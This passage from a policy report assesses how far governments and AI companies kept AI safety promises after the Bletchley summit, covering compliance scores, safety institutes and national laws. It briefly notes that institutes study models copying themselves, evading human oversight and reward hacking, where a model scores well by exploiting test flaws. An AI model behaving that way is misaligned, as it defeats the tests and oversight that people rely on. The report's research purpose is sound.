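| US and Canadian promises on environment and development, 1988–95 (Kokotsis and Daniels) | 0.43 | 43% | 72% |
| All G7 promises scored in Toronto (Kirton) | 0.56 | 56% | 78% |
| G20 summit in Rio, 2024 (Wu and Kaur) | 0.40 | 40% | 70% |
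| G7 summit in Kananaskis, 2025 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen) | 0.61 | 61% | 80% |

The G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, offers a case in which a government changed hands after making a promise. The Biden administration agreed to the Rio declaration in November 2024, but the Trump administration was in office for most of the following year, when Wu and Kaur were tracking delivery. The United States scored 27%, the lowest of any member. It scored 73% on the Kananaskis promises, which Trump agreed to. The subjects were different and the G7 average was higher, but no other government in both reports scored more than 12 points higher on the G7 promises than on the G20 ones. The contrast is consistent with Patell and Guest's "type shift" problem.

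Governments may be more likely to keep a pledge that includes a number and a date. *Mapping G20 Decisions Implementation* (2012), a study by HSE, a Moscow university, gave advanced economies 0.80 for their 2010 promise to halve their deficits by 2013 and stabilise or reduce debt by 2016. The G20's promise to refrain from protectionism scored −0.35, although HSE noted that leaders had repeated it at every summit. But HSE scored the deficit promise before either deadline, relying partly on projections, and deficits tend to shrink anyway when economies recover from a recession.

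### What the AI scores measure

G7 promises about AI have an average compliance score of 92%, and Kirton concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The average comes from only four promises. A 2018 promise about retraining workers scored 75%. In 2019 the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" to share AI research and best practices, and the G7 Research Group gave every member full marks in its *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020). A 2021 aim to rally partners around a "human centric approach" scored 94%.

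By Kirton's count, 21 of the 24 AI promises that leaders made in 2018 dealt with risks, but the only one with a score is the promise about retraining. Later scores don't cover promises about risks either, so none of these scores is evidence about whether governments keep promises on catastrophic risk. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives 94% for a promise that AI would foster inclusiveness at work, and van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave 88% each to promises about AI in small businesses and in energy systems.

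The G20 result is even less informative. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, gave all twenty members 100% on a promise to promote international cooperation on AI and further discussion of its governance. To get full marks, a member had to take some action that promoted cooperation and some action that furthered discussion. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility with a panel on AI, and a United Nations resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus.

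Under that rule, endorsing the Bletchley Declaration would presumably have counted as keeping the promise. But Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, which were not at Bletchley, received the same score as the countries that were. The score therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it does not help distinguish countries that attended from those that did not.

### Human rights treaties and the problem of who signs

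Human rights treaties are legally binding, but other states rarely punish a government for breaking one. Because some countries ratify and others don't, researchers can compare the two groups, which G7 scores do not allow. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Hathaway based the torture grades on the US State Department's annual country reports. Countries that had ratified generally behaved no better than otherwise expected, and on some measures worse. Hathaway suggested that ratifying lets a government express support for a norm and may relieve the pressure on it to change.

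Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, using a five-point scale of political repression for 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They found no sign that committing to treaties by itself reduced repression. But governments behaved better where their citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations, which could publicise the gap between a government's promises and its conduct.

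Both results are hard to interpret because governments choose whether to ratify, as they did with the monetary treaty that von Stein studied. Here, though, that selection can bias the results in either direction. Governments that already treat prisoners well lose little by ratifying a torture convention, which makes the treaty look effective. Repressive governments may ratify under pressure from foreign critics, which makes the treaty look useless or even harmful.

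Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, tried to deal with selection directly. The book distinguishes governments that ratify sincerely, those that ratify for appearances, and those that support a treaty's aims but fail to ratify because of domestic obstacles such as a difficult legislature. To isolate the treaty's effect, Simmons used factors that make ratification more or less likely but should not affect repression directly, such as how many neighbouring countries had ratified. The effect was clearest in countries that were partly democratic or moving towards democracy. People in stable democracies already had most of the rights, while people in harsh autocracies could not use a treaty in court or organise around it. The method is weakest in its assumption about neighbours, because a wave of reform in a region could raise ratification and reduce repression at the same time.

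Hathaway's pessimistic result may owe something to changing standards as well as to selection. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, argued that Amnesty International and the State Department had come to look harder for abuse and to count more acts as abuse. The same conduct would then get a worse score in later years, when more countries had ratified the torture convention. After adjusting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified the convention treated people better than others did.

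The treaty research gives some support to the soft-law argument that promises influence governments through people inside the country. But the mechanism Simmons describes depends partly on courts, and nobody can sue a government for neglecting the Bletchley Declaration.

### Climate pledges

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a plan for its emissions but does not legally oblige it to meet the target it sets. Most targets were years away when countries wrote them, so researchers have had to ask which ones people believe. *Determining the Credibility of Commitments in International Climate Policy* (Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, 2022) surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists who work on climate policy.

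The experts rated Europe's pledges highly for both ambition and credibility, though one might expect the boldest pledges to be the least believable. The quality and stability of a country's political institutions explained the credibility ratings better than the costs and benefits of cutting emissions did. These ratings measure expert opinion rather than whether governments kept their pledges, and an expert who admires a government may rate everything it does generously. Still, some respondents negotiate with these governments and see how they handle earlier promises.

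Governments have scored lower on climate promises than on G7 promises in general. According to *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 summit in Évian, the 103 G7 climate promises with scores average 74%, four points below the average for all subjects. An older study that Kokotsis and Daniels describe covered 83 promises that the United States and Canada made between 1988 and 1995. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the two governments averaged 81% for assistance to Russia and 73% for relieving poor countries' debts, but 34% for climate and −13% for biodiversity.

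Kokotsis and Daniels attribute the difference largely to the departments responsible. Finance ministries had long-established procedures for carrying out summit decisions, and their officials regularly met counterparts from the other G7 countries. Environment departments were newer and had fewer such procedures. The study covers only two countries, and their leaders may simply have favored money for Russia over emissions cuts. But if the explanation is right, it matters for AI, because in 2023 most governments had no established office responsible for frontier models.

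### Promises by AI companies

Companies have also made voluntary promises about AI, and researchers have scored these more closely than anything governments promised at Bletchley. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

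The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir gets no points in the first figure and full marks in the second. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models of that kind and many passed automatically.

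A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. Vague wording also made scoring harder. One commitment includes "protecting children", with no standard for how much protection is enough. Two people scored each answer independently, and before discussion they agreed on only 76% of the answers. The White House had also not set up a system to monitor what companies did, so Wang and colleagues could not tell whether a company had broken a commitment or had kept it without reporting it.

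The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments, which would be screening (companies signing up to what they already do). All 16 companies passed the question on reporting what their models can do, which also helps promote their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the question on sharing non-public information with the government.

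The promise that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 is easier to check. Sixteen developers signed at the time and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. These documents set out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do about it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025. The eight that had not included all three Chinese companies.

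Sixty per cent is a fairly poor result for a promise that a company could keep by writing and publishing a document. The figure also does not measure how good the frameworks are or whether companies follow them. The signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such framework in 2023, removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited the difficulty of acting alone, the same prisoner's dilemma that may discourage governments from regulating. The December 2025 count may be the last to measure only voluntary publication, because California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026.

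### What carries over to governments and AI

Of the factors that might explain whether governments keep their pledges, domestic backing has the most consistent support in this research. The evidence includes the finance ministries' record, Simmons's results for partly democratic countries and the climate experts' emphasis on political institutions. The fall in the American score after a change of president is consistent with this. An endorsement should therefore be a better sign of action at home when the government has a responsible department, a budget and support in its legislature.

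The evidence that specific wording helps governments keep promises is weaker than people often assume. The critical minerals roadmap was among the most specific promises at Kananaskis and had the lowest score. Specific wording makes failure visible, so it can lower a government's score while making the score more informative. Deadlines have a similar effect. The deficit promise did well, but many companies missed a clear deadline after Seoul. Wang and colleagues make a good case that nobody can know whether a promise has been kept without monitoring, but none of these studies compares similar promises with and without it, so its effect on behaviour remains uncertain.

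These averages are a poor guide to whether governments will regulate frontier AI. Researchers score only what leaders promised, and no government promised at Bletchley to pass a frontier-specific rule, so a G7 score of 78% does not mean a 78% chance of such regulation. Much of the Bletchley text might not qualify for scoring, because the Toronto manual excludes general statements of aspiration. The manual also treats "recognize", the verb ministers used in Seoul, as weak.

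It is reasonable to expect governments to keep nearly 100% of loosely worded promises to cooperate on AI, but governments that did not endorse the declaration would probably do as well. For promises of a measurable change, the one-third average from the early G7 summits is a better starting point, though it comes from economic policy in another era. More recently, two in five of the Seoul companies had not kept their promise ten months after its deadline, even though journalists and researchers were watching and no legislature had to agree. A government that must pass a law against the wishes of its own AI industry has a harder task, and it has less reason to try if the declaration it endorsed set no deadline.

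## Safety institutes and other specific promises: what was delivered

At least nine of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration have founded a safety institute, and the European Union has an AI Office that does similar work. Founding an institute is the clearest way to act on the declaration. A government can do it without passing a law or overcoming objections from its AI industry, and needs only a modest budget and staff who can test models.

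| Body | Parent | Start | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | Science department; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | November 2023 | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff |
| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | November 2023 | $10 million allocated in March 2024 |
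| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year |
| European Union: AI Office | European Commission | May 2024 | Much less than Britain's initial £100 million |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | Plans for 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff |
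| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation department | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France: INESIA | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat | January 2025 | Draws on existing state laboratories |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and IT ministry | Announced January 2025 | Up to 200 million rupees at first |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

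Britain spends at least five times as much each year on its AI Security Institute as any other government with a figure in the table spends on its own. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Most of the other institutes are small research units, and some are partly new names for things that already existed.

The other 19 Bletchley countries have no comparable body. Kenya joined the international network of institutes without giving details of one of its own. Germany and Italy joined too, but seem to have relied on the EU office and existing agencies. China is harder to classify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) noted that a document from a Communist Party plenum had committed China to an institute. Several Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association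 in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, but it is a coalition of existing organisations and mainly represents China abroad.

Endorsing the Bletchley text was therefore a weak predictor of which countries would found an institute. Endorsing the Seoul Declaration, as ten countries' leaders did in May 2024, was a much better one. Eight of those ten countries (80%) have an institute, compared with one of the other 18 Bletchley countries (6%), India. But at least four of the eight (Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada) had founded or announced theirs before the leaders met. This is screening, since the declaration mostly attracted governments that were already making the effort. Australia is the clearest exception, because it had no institute when it endorsed the declaration and took another 18 months to announce one.

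### Whether the summits caused the institutes

Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with the creation of the institutes, naming the British and American ones. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's primary authors, has since become a director of the British institute and in November 2026 co-wrote its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The claim could still be right, but the dates are a better test of it than the memo's assessment.

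Ritchie and colleagues describe how the British government under Rishi Sunak announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023, before it announced a summit. The taskforce was meant largely to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI and encourage businesses and public services to adopt it. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak, discussed existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced the summit in June, and the government refocused the taskforce on safety under a new chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November it converted the taskforce into Britain's AI Safety Institute.

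The summit cannot explain the original funding. It might explain why the government redirected that funding to safety, but the May meeting explains it at least as well. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to that meeting, at which, Sunak recalled, the executives said that the pace of development surprised "even" them. If the meeting persuaded Sunak both to hold the summit and to set up the institute, neither caused the other.

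The United States announced its safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, the same week that President Biden issued his executive order on AI. The order covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as frontier models, and officials are unlikely to have written something that broad for a two-day summit. The summit probably affected the order's timing more than its content.

Later hosts followed a similar pattern. South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, the month it held the second summit, and opened it six months later. France created INESIA on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. India announced its institute on 30 January, shortly before it co-chaired the Paris meeting and about a year before it hosted the next one. These governments appear to have timed their plans to have something to announce. INESIA in particular was easy to have ready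 by a given date because it coordinates existing state laboratories and did not need a new legal entity.

But a summit deadline can also cause a government to act. A plan that would have stalled for two years may go ahead because the president is about to host foreign leaders. The dates alone don't show whether a government merely brought forward an announcement or would have dropped the idea without the summit.

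The claim by Velasco and colleagues is weakest for the two institutes they name, and better supported by the countries that did not host a summit. Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia all adopted the safety institute model, which no government had used before November 2023. The network that leaders agreed to form in Seoul gave them a practical reason, since a country needed someone to send to its meetings. Singapore redesignated a research centre it had opened in 2022. The summits probably helped the model spread, but they did so through British and American example and the prospect of joining the network.

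### What the new names changed

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Observers took this to mean that the institute would stay away from subjects such as biased algorithms and free speech. National security was already an interest in 2023, when the UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that some tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them.

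The change seems to have made little difference to work on catastrophic risk. The institute still studies misuse and loss of control, including whether models can copy themselves or evade human oversight, two of the abilities that worried ministers in Seoul. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains that in July 2026 the government broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. The move puts the institute closer to decision-makers but gives it no new powers.

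The American renaming went further. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's duties include representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples but does not mention loss of control, which was half of the danger described at Bletchley.

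Yet the centre tests more than it used to. In August 2024 it had agreements with two companies, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as giving it access to major new models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that by May 2026 it had renegotiated those agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities and signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The centre still does some work on loss of control. One team studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting flaws in the test, and NIST has published practices for handling incidents that occur while models are being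 trained and evaluated.

The centre got its present name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the whole federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, so the name does not mean that the centre now studies only superhuman systems. NIST's current list of the centre's duties is almost word for word the one that SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, gave after the 2025 renaming, except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

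The centre's future is unsettled, despite its testing record. On 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of which was hiring. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, an administration can redirect the centre much as Lutnick did.

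The international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, including whether they would leak sensitive information. In April 2026 the British technology secretary said that Britain would use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In May 2026 Britain and Australia made a separate agreement between their institutes, announced in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*.

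Joint testing has continued through changes of government and two changes in terminology. This is roughly what the theory of cheap talk would predict for a promise to test jointly.

### Testing by permission

Only the EU AI Office can compel a frontier developer to cooperate. Under the EU's AI Act it can request documents, evaluate models, require a company to reduce serious risks and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) dates the Act's duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The summits had little to do with these powers. The European Parliament had added general-purpose systems to its version of the bill in June 2023, five months before the Bletchley summit.

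The British and American institutes rely on companies' consent to test models. In spring 2024, many developers had still not let either institute test their most advanced models before release. Access later improved, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark praised the British institute for testing as quickly as a technology startup. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two months later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that only the United States had similar access (IT Pro, *Reports*).

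Within weeks, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, Ruberry reported on 9 September in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). By 25 September it had declined a second time, according to Kelly in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On the same day, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, on the grounds that "they're American companies". In October, Narayan said that the institute would keep its access before release, Stan reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

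Britain's institute was the best funded in the table, yet a request from another government to two private companies still interrupted its work. A bigger budget would not have helped, but a legal right of access to the companies' models might have. The companies and their models are in the United States, however, so a British law would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments.

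The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, drew a similar lesson in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report says that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also obliges nobody to act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists the lack of statutory powers of access among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

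In 2024, Belfield outlined three possible steps. Companies would first share their own safety tests, then the institutes would run independent ones, and eventually regulators might use the results to decide whether a company could release a model. The second step has partly happened in Britain and the United States, but neither country's institute can block a release.

### The scientific report and the missing thresholds

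Governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a regular report on the state of the science, written by an international group of experts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group. The British institute published an interim version in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A second followed in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit, even though the summits had dropped the language that led to the report.

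The report is blunter than those texts. *AI safety report*, Rowe's article for a security industry magazine, highlights the report's conclusion that the future of general-purpose AI is "remarkably uncertain". The possibilities the report covers include terrorism aided by general-purpose AI and humanity losing control of the technology, with severe dangers to public safety perhaps only a few years away. A government can support such a report without accepting any duty to respond to it, and the experts do nearly all the work. These are good reasons to expect delivery, but they also make it weak evidence of how a government would treat its own developers.

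The Seoul ministers set themselves a harder task when they planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. Such a threshold might specify how much help with making a biological weapon is too much for a model to give. Once governments had agreed on one, they would have found it awkward to do nothing when a model crossed it.

Governments already had another kind of threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model. The AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and Biden's order used 10²⁶. Belfield explains that regulators use computing power as a stand-in for a model's abilities because often nobody knows what a model can do until after training. Officials can use these thresholds to choose which models to examine, but not to judge whether the results are acceptable, which is what the Seoul ministers wanted to settle.

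The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, then did some preparatory work, holding a public consultation on risk thresholds in summer 2024. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration a year later contained any thresholds or a plan to produce them. In November 2026, the British MPs put "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first on their list of gaps. Britain had co-hosted the summit where ministers made the promise, so its parliament would presumably know if shared thresholds existed. The thresholds in use are mainly those that companies wrote for themselves in their safety frameworks.

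The ministers' wording committed them only to an ambition, which a consultation arguably honours. They did not meet the stronger commitment in the British press release.

The contrast with the scientific report fits the idea that governments deliver on research more readily than on anything that might restrain their companies. But the promise may also have failed because the science of measuring these risks was immature, and because 27 countries and the EU would have had to agree on how much danger the public should tolerate. The French hosts also had different priorities and no particular reason to finish a British and Korean project. We can't tell from one failed promise which of these mattered most.

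### How costly an institute is

Unlike an endorsement, a safety institute costs money every year, and so far governments have kept paying. None of the institutes in the table had closed by autumn 2026, but governments had dropped the claim about catastrophic harm from their summit texts within 15 months of Bletchley.

But the amounts are small. The budget for Australia's institute is about A$7.5 million a year, which a government might well spend for a seat in the network or to help its own AI industry. The American case is a more serious problem. The Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, including its requirement that frontier developers report their training runs and safety tests. But it kept the institute, used it to assess Chinese models and defend American companies abroad, and signed up more developers. Governments with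 very different views of catastrophic risk evidently want a body that can test models.

An invented example shows how much an institute's legal powers matter as evidence of commitment. Suppose a government in a rich country with an AI industry has a 30% chance of being committed, and that 90% of committed governments and 60% of uncommitted ones in such countries set up a voluntary institute. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so learning that a government has set one up raises the chance that it is committed from 30% to 39%. If 40% of committed governments and 5% of uncommitted ones give their institute a legal right to test models before release, the likelihood ratio is 8, and learning that a government has done so raises the chance from 30% to 77%.

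Defenders of the voluntary institutes can fairly say that powers were always supposed to come later. The British institute's founding document argued that governments needed to understand the technology before they could regulate it well, and a government that legislated in 2023 might have written bad rules. That was a good reason to begin without powers, so their absence in the first year or two was weak evidence of anything. The argument is weaker in Britain after three years of testing. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become an independent regulator, says the government has already promised to make it a statutory body. In August 2026 Narayan said only that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed necessary. When Anthropic declined to submit a model the following month, the institute still had no right to see it.

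## National laws compared: countries that endorsed Bletchley and countries that did not

A government needs a law to compel a developer to give it access to a model, although a safety institute can request access without one. Of the 29 countries that have endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, counting New Zealand, seven have a frontier-specific rule in force at national level. Six are members of the European Union and share a single law, and the seventh is South Korea.

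| Strongest national measure | Endorsers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-specific rule in force | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, through the EU's AI Act | August 2025 |
| Frontier-specific rule in force | South Korea | January 2026 |
| General AI law without a frontier-specific rule | Japan | September 2025 |
| Binding rules for particular AI services, no general law | China | Since 2022 |
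| Frontier-specific rule revoked, leaving only state laws | United States | January 2025 |
| Bill pending | Brazil | Passed by the Senate December 2024 |
| Bill pending | Chile, Türkiye | Introduced 2024 |
| Bill lapsed | Canada | January 2025 |
| Law promised or planned | United Kingdom, Switzerland, Australia | 2024, February 2025, November 2026 |
| Voluntary guidance or a strategy | India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates | 2023 to 2026 |

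The entries for the smaller countries are the least certain. A bill in Kenya or the Philippines could advance or lapse without much notice abroad, and Prabhakar and colleagues warn that failing to find a provision does not always mean it is absent. The count of frontier-specific rules is more certain, because a law binding the leading developers would attract attention wherever it passed.

### The European Union

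The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Its rules for frontier models apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack, as 김 explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026), a Korean survey of frontier laws. The Act covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it binds American and Chinese companies too.

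The duties began in August 2025, but the EU could not fine developers for breaking them until 2 August 2026, so the record of enforcement with penalties is only four months long. Companies whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

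In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and policing moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment also softened a requirement that companies teach their staff about AI, and banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

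The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as Sarah Pearce of the law firm K&L Gates noted. In one minor change affecting these duties, the European Commission lost its power to formally approve the code of practice for these models. The European Union justified this by saying that such codes have limited legal effect.

The EU delayed many of its rules on AI but kept the one specific to frontier models. This is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than it looks. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, so delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force. They also affect a small number of mostly foreign companies, whereas the duties on high-risk systems would have affected thousands of European businesses and public bodies, which had much more reason to lobby for a delay.

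The European Parliament had voted for this rule before Bletchley, and the Commission had proposed the Act itself in April 2021. The first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and legislators added them because generative AI was spreading quickly, according to a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

Events just after the summit weaken the case that endorsement predicts regulation. Less than three weeks after endorsing the declaration, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached that December, largely because the Parliament insisted. So three of the seven endorsing countries that now have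 a frontier-specific rule argued against one shortly after the summit.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has one set of duties for "high-impact" AI, which makes decisions in fields such as energy, transport and finance, and another for "high-performance" AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system can fall under both. Only the high-performance duties, in Article 32, are specific to frontier AI.

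According to 김, Article 32 applies only to systems that meet three conditions. A system must have been trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced AI technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The company responsible must then identify, assess and reduce the risks, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and send the results to the science minister.

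The rule initially applied to no one. Jie reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026) that when the Act took effect, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met its conditions. Outside researchers had already estimated that a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, so officials were presumably relying on the other conditions or lacked confirmed figures from the companies.

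Korea's penalties are very small. The government can fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. For a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million, about 15,000 times as much. Korea has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

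The Act could still become stronger. In December 2025 the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties altogether, Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). Legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between late June and early August 2026, according to 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026). One would let the government designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety, because its sponsors thought the existing law inadequate for such models. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. But some of the bills would loosen the Act, for instance by exempting simple photo editing from the labelling rules. By September a group reviewing the Act had begun drafting its own amendments, 이 reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026).

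Of the endorsers, South Korea is the most likely to have been influenced by the summits. It hosted the second one in May 2024, its legislature passed the Act that December, and a deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, told reporters that the government was working from "the most basic level of global consensus". This fits the soft-law account, in which a shared statement makes the first domestic step easier. But a parliamentary subcommittee had approved an early version of the bill in February 2023, before Britain announced a summit. The figure of 10²⁶ operations also appears in President Biden's executive order but in none of the summit texts. The summits may have helped Korea add a frontier-specific rule to a bill it already wanted, but the order of events is not enough to show whether they did.

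### Japan, Singapore and India

Japan passed a general AI law in 2025, which took full effect on 1 September of that year. The government can ask companies for information, issue guidance and disclose publicly when a company does not comply, but the law sets no fines or criminal penalties for companies. A large Japanese company might take a ministry's public criticism very seriously, but an American developer with few ties to Japan has less reason to.

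Singapore relies on detailed voluntary frameworks, which do not themselves penalize companies that ignore them. They cover how a company should govern its AI internally and where it should keep people involved in decisions. A tool called AI Verify lets companies test their systems and report the results. In January 2026, Singapore issued a separate framework for AI agents.

India published voluntary guidelines in November 2025 that propose light regulation and a database of AI incidents. Its data-protection law is binding but not specific to frontier AI.

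Singapore's case shows that a policy can be thorough without being binding. Prabhakar and colleagues designed their August 2026 framework for evaluating national AI policy partly to score these qualities separately. An evaluator collects everything a government has adopted by a fixed date, including laws, strategies, guidance and budgets, and scores it all together on 25 criteria. Each part of a criterion gets a score from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a fully specified provision). The criteria fall into five equally weighted categories: risk and safety, feasibility, scope, users' rights, and economic and social benefits. Singapore could score well for describing a safety practice but badly for enforceability.

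The category scores show how seriously a government takes catastrophic risk better than the total does, because two countries can have the same total and differ greatly on safety. Suppose one country scores 2 for risk and safety, 3 for feasibility, 4 for scope, 4 for rights and 5 for economic benefits, while another, also averaging 3.6, scores 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 in the same order.

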